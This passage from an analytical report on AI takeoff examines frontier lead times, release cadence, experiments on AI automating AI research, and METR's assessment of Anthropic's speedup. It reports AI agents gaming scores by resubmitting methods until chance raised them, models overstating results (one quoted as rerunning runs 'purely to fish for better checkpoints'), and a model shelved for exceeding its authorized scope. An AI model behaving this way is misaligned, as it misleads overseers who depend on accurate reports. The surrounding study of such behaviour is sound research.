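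How much of the followers' speed comes from distillation matters a great deal for takeover, because if most of it does, a leader could slow them down by refusing to sell its best model. The headline of The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation is one reason the model is weak at hacking. This would make sense if the leaders' public models refuse to write attacks, since a model trained on their answers then couldn't learn that skill from them. But DeepSeek's RL results and Meta's recovery suggest that a capable company would still follow, perhaps some months later than it does now.

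### Release intervals since 2020

Companies also replace their own models much more often than they used to. The table lists three companies' main releases and leaves out cheaper versions and minor updates. Deciding which releases count as main is partly a matter of judgment.

| Company | 2020 to 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 (June 2020), GPT-3.5 (March 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (May), o1 (December) | o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.2 (December) | GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 (September), GPT-6.2 (November) |
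| Anthropic | Claude (March 2023), Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (February), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Opus 4 (May), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November) | Opus 4.6 (February), Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (June), Opus 5 (July), Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (September), Fable 5.2 (November) |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February), Gemini 4 Argon (October), Gemini 4 Carbon (November) |

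Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI took more than 16 months on average to release a new top model. In 2026 it averaged a little over two months. Anthropic's average fell from about four and a half months before Opus 4.5 to six weeks after it. Google's releases are less regular, and it went more than seven months without a new top model in 2026.

Releases were especially frequent in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagship models from all three companies within ten days. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), which includes smaller models and Meta's, counts 44 releases from the four companies in 2026 up to November 18. Twelve of those came in the last six weeks, or two a week, up from fewer than one a week before that.

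### Faster progress or smaller steps?

If each new model were as big an improvement as the last, this record would show an enormous acceleration. Each one isn't. OpenAI's models allow a rough calculation:

- From GPT-4 to GPT-5 the ECI score rose by 24 points in 29 months, or about 10 a year. OpenAI made four main releases on the way, counting GPT-5, so they came seven months apart and added 6 points each.
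- From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it rose by 16 points in 13 months, or about 15 a year. There were five main releases, which came two and a half months apart and added about 3 points each.

The interval between releases shrank by a factor of 2.8. Faster progress accounts for a factor of 1.5, and smaller gains per release for the remaining 1.9. Counting minor versions would make the gain per release look smaller still, but would not change the gain per year. The faster progress agrees with Epoch AI's finding that the best scores have risen faster since April 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* also describes the jumps as faster but smaller.

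Faster growth in the index also explains only part of the fall in lead times. The typical lead fell from GPT-4's 352 days to about 50, a factor of seven, while the index's growth rate less than doubled. The rest reflects smaller improvements between models and more companies able to make them. GPT-4 was also unusually far ahead when it came out, so comparing later models with it makes their leads look short.

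One reason for the smaller steps is that a company can keep training an existing base model with RL and release the result whenever it is good enough, without pretraining a new one. Short intervals between releases can also reflect real progress. Todd notes that Opus 4.6 was clearly better at practical tasks than Opus 4.5, which was less than three months old. The number of releases is a poor measure of progress because companies choose when to release.

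Smaller steps make a public surprise less likely. Rivals, governments and outside testers now see a new model from each leading company at least every few months, and it usually scores only a few points above the last one. That favors the gradual view as long as the companies release what they have.

### Models the public doesn't see

Epoch gives this as a reason why its estimate of the open models' lag may be too low. Leading companies sometimes keep their best models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. There are several recent cases:

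- Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws. The public got Fable 5 two months later.
- According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to verified organizations and some business customers. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber, which PYMNTS says found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers.
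- Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

In addition, Mowshowitz reports that progress at Anthropic looks faster when one includes the unreleased models that the company showed METR.

When the leader withholds a model, its real lead is longer than its public lead by the time it holds the model back. If followers trail the public frontier by four months and the leader's best model is two months ahead of its public one, they trail the leader by six months. This correction is large for open-weight developers, who publish most of what they have. It is smaller between the leading companies because they all hold something back, so the lag changes only by the difference in how long they do so.

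Mythos Preview is the best test so far of how far rivals trail the leader. Its estimated ECI score was about the same as that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI reported that both companies' April models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Anthropic had a more capable model than outsiders knew, but its nearest competitor was about to release one of similar ability.

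A follower can copy a leader's model more easily than it can match the leader's compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, its April 2026 model, with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fiftieth of what Grok 4 took. A follower can evidently get good scores on that budget, but it would have far fewer chips to run its model on, which would matter more if companies started to use AI systems as researchers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. The largest US companies are spending so heavily on data centers that most followers are falling further behind in compute, even where their scores keep up. A four-month lag on benchmarks could therefore hide a much larger gap in how much work a company's AI systems can do.

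### What a four-month lag becomes if the leader speeds up

All these lags come from a period in which the leaders and followers improved at similar speeds. The fast scenario is about what happens when they don't. Suppose a follower is four months behind, and AI then begins to do so much of the leader's research that the leader progresses five times as fast as before. Call the amount the field used to gain in a month one month of progress. The leader now gains five of these in each calendar month and the follower gains one, so after t months the gap is

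G = 4 + (5 − 1) × t months of progress.

It doubles from four to eight in a single month. A milder speedup takes longer to do this.

| Calendar months since the speedup began | Gap if the leader is twice as fast | Gap if the leader is five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 6 | 10 | 28 |

At the recent rate of progress, an eight-month lead is about 9 points on the ECI, a little more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That lead is useful but hardly overwhelming. A 28-month lead would be about 33 points, almost the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive, and benchmark points may be a poor measure of it.

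Epoch's way of measuring the lag would not show the speedup at first. It measures how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. For the first four months, the follower would still be reaching levels that the leader reached before the speedup, so the measured lag would stay at four months. The gap in points would widen during that time, but outsiders would see this only if the leader published its new scores.

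The table assumes that the follower never speeds up. But if the leader accelerated because its AI reached a certain ability, the follower's AI will reach the same ability four months later. By then the gap is 4 + 4 × 4 = 20 months of progress, roughly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the follower then also moves five times as fast, the gap stops growing. The leader is still only four calendar months ahead, although each of those months is worth much more. To keep pulling away, it has to accelerate further, or something has to keep the follower slow:

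- The leader must not sell the model that does the research. If rivals can buy access, it speeds up their work too, but keeping it back costs the leader revenue.
- The methods must stay secret while the gap opens, even though employees can leave and spies have a strong reason to try.
- The follower must lack either the skill to build a similar system from what it already knows or the compute to run enough copies of it. Open-weight developers may well lack the compute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not.
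- Governments must not force the leader to share its model or stop.

The result also depends heavily on the initial lag. Anthropic needed about seven weeks to draw level with GPT-5.5 Pro. With that lag, a fivefold speedup that the rival reproduces on schedule would create a gap of only about eight months of progress. The leader would have to use its advantage within those seven weeks, while a leader with a six-month head start would have six months, by which time its gap would reach 30 months.

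## Experiments on how well AI does AI research

A leading company would need AI that speeds up its research several times over to pull away from its rivals. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments to see how close AI is to that. The results also bear on the premise that AI research done by AI would sustain its own acceleration, because that feedback loop can't start until AI does most of the work of improving AI.

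*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Most benchmarks cover the software engineering involved, and far fewer test whether an AI can choose a worthwhile idea or recognize that one has failed.

### Randomized trials with programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random for each task. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster. Dubach (2026) calls this a perception gap of 39 points, which is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains from AI.

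METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect.

METR thinks these numbers understate the real gain, mainly because AI had become too useful for the design to work:

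- Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.
- Some were less likely to finish a task when the draw denied them AI, and one finished none of those tasks.
- People who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

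METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to account for the missing tasks and programmers. It estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions that deliberately favored a large effect. Its author does not present this as a best guess.

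This kind of trial therefore works less well the more AI helps, so it would be poor at detecting the start of a takeoff. METR is considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks or having each person work either entirely with AI or entirely without it.

The time a task takes also does not measure the quality of the result. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark.

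### Tests with a score to beat

AI does far better when someone has defined the goal and a computer can measure progress toward it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test the company repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

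The gain depends on how much waste the original code contains. A company's main training code contains much less, because engineers have spent years removing it, so a 52-fold saving there is unlikely. The comparison with humans also shows only how long a person needs to reach a fourfold gain, not how large a gain a person could reach in a month.

Anthropic also tested Claude agents on a problem beyond making code faster: finding ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

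*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied this approach to ten kinds of bad behavior in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that get around safety training. For each behavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results but never saw the test questions.

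For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten behaviors, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The AI methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

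Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the agents, unlike the people, could revise their methods after each score. The winning AI method was the best of about 150, so some of its lead is luck. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The gains on the unseen benchmark suggest that luck was not the main factor.

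A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from a flagged attempt.

The last experiment in the paper comes closest to AI improving AI. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. That version then scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviors, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. But Sonnet 5 could not propose new training methods, the early version had already had some safety training, and the audit measured only the behaviors Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

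Chen and colleagues expect hard-to-score research to be different. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where nobody can reliably check the work, people and AI may miss the same systematic errors, and a company could wrongly conclude that its next model is safe.

### Research questions without a fixed score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about how to control a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model have drifted away from what it can handle. The researchers who had spent months on each question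 graded the agents' papers.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, further credits for experiments and full internet access. The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The original researchers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

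Both papers were nevertheless clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, rejected them all and then spent more than 100 hours defending the claim that no such detector could work. Both agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

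The agents also received plenty of useful criticism. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the human experts, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance. But the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could use their scores as a reward in RL and improve AI's research judgment the way they improved its mathematics. The experiment can't show that AI reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

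Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software, and most of the failures recurred. GPT-5.6 Sol did spend its whole $3,000 budget, in just over two days, but it used most of the money to try out ideas and had little left to test the best one properly.

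Two newer benchmarks measure how well AI does this kind of work. One is InnovationEval, whose first results Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining, then compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for its method's slower training. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain.

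Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". When agents do this, someone has to check every result, which uses up some of the time the agents save. Kirgis and colleagues saw no such behavior, perhaps because their agents had no single score to raise.

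*FrontierCS 2* (2026) is broader, with 48 tasks in 13 areas of computer science. Each task starts from a published paper and its code, with the paper's main contribution deleted. The agent has to improve the remaining code, and hidden tests compare its version with the original. The strongest of the 12 agents roughly matched the original on the median task. Most runs that beat the original on the combined score still did worse on at least one measure.

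The largest experiment had similar results. From August to November 2026, more than 900 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server, reviewed each other's work and founded their own journal. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a blind comparison of 202 of their papers with recent human ones. The agents' papers scored higher on experimental rigor (9.0 to 7.0 out of 10), while the human papers scored higher on novelty (7.5 to 7.1) and significance (7.3 to 7.0).

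The judges were two AI systems, so the small human lead on novelty could reflect their preferences. People also chose the general topics and set the budgets. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, which is better behavior than Epoch saw.

### Why one fast step speeds up the whole so little

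When AI speeds up only one part of research, the whole project speeds up by less. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI does the coding 50 times faster, those 40 days shrink to 0.8 but the other 60 remain. The project then takes 60.8 days, which is about 1.6 times faster.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a step makes up a share p of the work and becomes s times faster, then

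overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Even if coding took no time, the project would go only 1.67 times faster. Dubach puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development. By this formula, doubling coding speed would make development as a whole only 14% to 21% faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Those steps 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
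| 70% | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

The share of the work AI can do therefore matters more than how fast AI does it. Gains are small for a long time, then rise steeply as AI takes over the last steps. If AI works 50 times as fast as people, raising its share of the work from 40% to 70% roughly doubles the overall pace, while raising it from 90% to 99% roughly quadruples it. Smooth progress in AI ability could in this way cause a fairly sudden acceleration in research, but only if AI can learn the last steps.

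Some of those steps have little to do with intelligence. Experiments take time to run, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study could try so many methods only because each took half an hour to train. The researchers expect slower progress on harder problems, which may show up only when a model works for days. Checking is another such step, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

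The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. If coding takes almost no effort, a team can try ideas it would otherwise have skipped, and the gain can exceed 1.6. How large the gain can get depends on how well extra coding and experiments substitute for the scarcer inputs, which is a question for economic models.

### What is left for human judgment

Engineering is no longer the main obstacle in most of these experiments, but it remains one. In a follow-up to InnovationEval, even models that knew the paper's method, from memory or from being given the text, failed to match its results. This suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. OpenAI's own figures, reported in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, show that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex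 coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

Choosing the next experiment is harder to assess. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose poorly, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement between the two models is more informative, though a Claude judge may favor its own style.

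People disagree about how much AI's lack of research judgment matters. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up most of the work without good research taste. Kirgis and colleagues accept that open-ended research may not be essential to faster AI progress, and say nobody knows how much frontier work depends on it.

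Their own experiment also shows why the distinction matters. The agents worked hard and mostly honestly, but in the wrong direction, and more of them would probably have produced more papers like these. By contrast, Chen and colleagues got good results from agents that mostly used standard methods from the literature, because the agents could use the score to decide which attempts to keep. A company that can score attempts at its research problems in this way will get much more from AI than one that can't.

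### How quickly the results aged

| Experiment | AI tested | Result | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Tools of early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer | Within a year, METR thought AI probably made programmers faster |
| Anthropic's training-code test | Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 times faster | About 52 times faster 11 months later |
| Anthropic's next-step test | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Beat the researcher in 51% of cases | 64% five months later |
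| Shadow evaluations | Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Original researchers rejected both papers by Opus 4.8 | Newer models from both companies by September 2026 |
| InnovationEval | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | At best 15% of the human gain | GPT-6 Astra scored higher, probably because it remembered the paper |

Findings about engineering went out of date within a year. There is less evidence on judgment, because nobody has yet published a repeat of the shadow evaluations with newer models.

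InnovationEval became outdated for a different reason. By the time Epoch wrote up its results, the newest models had probably been trained on the paper, so the test could no longer show whether they would have invented its method. Tests of originality need a steady supply of unpublished work because each one stops working when its answer becomes public.

Outsiders may not be able to test the models that matter most. Kirgis and colleagues left out Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits affected Epoch's test, Fable 5's poor result understates what Anthropic's researchers can get from an unrestricted version.

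## What is measured inside the AI companies

AI companies use their most capable models before anyone else can test them, so the best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from the companies' own records. The companies count the code that AI writes, rate how much of their research it leads, ask employees how much faster it makes them, and track how quickly their models improve. These measurements are evidence about whether AI research done by AI would sustain its own acceleration. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its records for eleven weeks, which produced the strongest evidence so far that this feedback has begun.

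### Counting the code that AI writes

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into shared projects) in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code.

These shares are weak evidence about speed. A programmer who used to type a function and now asks Claude for it raises the share, whether or not this saves any time. The share also stops at 100%, but AI's contribution could keep growing for years after that.

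The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Every economic model Kwa tried gave this result, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

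One common type of model assumes that research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding was a third of a researcher's job, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research. But if half of today's merged code were padding, useful code would have grown only fourfold, giving 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6 times as much research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. When Kwa published it, Claude had checked the mathematics, but no person besides Kwa had.

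### Rating who leads the research

Anthropic introduced a more ambitious measure in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It rates how far Claude has taken over the company's AI research. Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings, so they depend on how well Claude judges its own work.

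Suppose the 26% refers to working time. If Claude did its part instantly and everything else took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that research would go only 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times faster. Any larger speedup would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

Two dates are also too few to show the shape of the trend. If it is linear, Claude would lead half of the research by February 2027 and all of it a year later. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of the year. The last tasks are probably the hardest to hand over, and they matter most for overall speed.

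In *Research acceleration*, from September 6, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached a milestone it had set itself, an "automated research intern". Such a system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" toward it.

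Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI's abilities in real work grow more slowly than benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam looked at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon had predicted. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a machine can score. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI, so these figures don't directly contradict what METR found at Anthropic.

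### METR's objections to a staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had reached the ceiling of most of its autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

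METR reviewed the argument and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several problems with the survey:

- The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
- Five of the 16 employees chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic then sent messages to those five to clarify what they meant, which could have pushed them toward lower answers.
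- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold.
- The survey opened by telling employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether a stricter safety level applied. A table then asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the messages. METR's most important objection was to Anthropic's question, because AI could greatly speed up research long before it could replace a researcher. If AI did all the coding, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction, progress could become much faster and the answer might still be no.

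METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. But METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original risk report. It recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research, which could give earlier warning than employees' opinions.

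Todd mentions a similar survey of 18 researchers about Claude Mythos Preview, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Surveys this small can detect a dramatic change, but they can't reliably distinguish a 1.3x speedup from a 2x speedup.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to study how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Its staff held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmark scores, algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, merged code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items and excluded some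 sensitive topics from the interviews.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, reports that most of the staff involved now think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR had thought a marked speedup would be surprising, because progress depends heavily on compute and gets harder as researchers use up the easier improvements.

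The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR's chart shows a recent pace of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.

Anthropic had already published lower estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company gave a speedup of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

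| Estimate of Anthropic's speedup | Times the earlier pace | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 | Mowshowitz |
| Documentation for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | Infobae |
| AECI with unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR |
| AECI under other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | Bot Mutiny |
| AECI with other developers' models included | 1.4 | Bot Mutiny |
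| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) | METR |

The estimate of 1.4 suggests that part of the speedup is specific to Anthropic. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year and it temporarily fell to 15, recent growth of 29 points a year would be a speedup of about 1.45 over the normal pace, compared with about 1.93 over the slower one. The confidence interval doesn't cover this error, because it reflects uncertainty about the two slopes and not about whether the earlier period is a fair baseline.

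Other problems could make the estimate too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it notes that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. But the index favors tasks with easily checked answers, and METR is less sure how much progress has sped up on messier work.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by scaling training compute faster than before, though its training compute and staff could both have kept growing at the usual rate. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, this would mean that without AI it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Other causes probably played a large part when the speedup began in late 2025.

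Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds them up mostly by assisting them and makes few contributions entirely by itself. This is consistent with the index in which Claude leads about a quarter of the work. METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Employees reported much larger gains than the AECI shows. According to The Indian Express, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. In METR's own first trial, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

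A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in two steps:

1. AI has sped up gains in algorithmic efficiency but not the growth of training compute. If both used to contribute equally to progress, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Cotra's range for this factor is two to three.
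2. Researchers need both labor and compute for experiments to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally, in a simple model, a threefold gain in efficiency growth requires a ninefold gain in labor. Cotra's range is four to nine.

Cotra then raises the figure to about ten, because better algorithms get harder to find as research speeds up. This matches the polls, but both numbers are rough, and the assumption that experiments and labor matter equally may be wrong.

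METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It inferred a significant risk that progress could speed up again, and warned that this could make extreme and dangerous abilities emerge suddenly. However, METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in this conclusion either.

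The twofold speedup is the best direct evidence for the first half of the fast scenario's loop, in which better AI makes AI research faster. It is much weaker evidence that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's compute and staff were still growing, and a self-sustaining acceleration would continue without that growth. The ratio of 1.9 also compares two average speeds, so it could be the same whether research was still accelerating or had roughly doubled in speed and then levelled off.

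The result favors the view that AI feedback can be strong over the view that compute alone sets the pace. It implies that a takeoff would be shorter in either case, but it is weaker evidence about whether one would take months or years, because people who expect a gradual takeoff also expect AI to speed up research before it can do all of it.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts and describe them in general terms. Anthropic had more power over the earlier May review, which it could have blocked entirely, but it made no cuts to it.

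Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that information about the causes of the speedup was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research.

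Readers therefore have to trust METR, particularly on the attribution to AI and on the bottlenecks. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine it. METR is an outside group that could read everything and was still unsure, which is different from a company making confident claims about itself. But METR chose its own interpretation, and nobody outside METR and Anthropic can test it.

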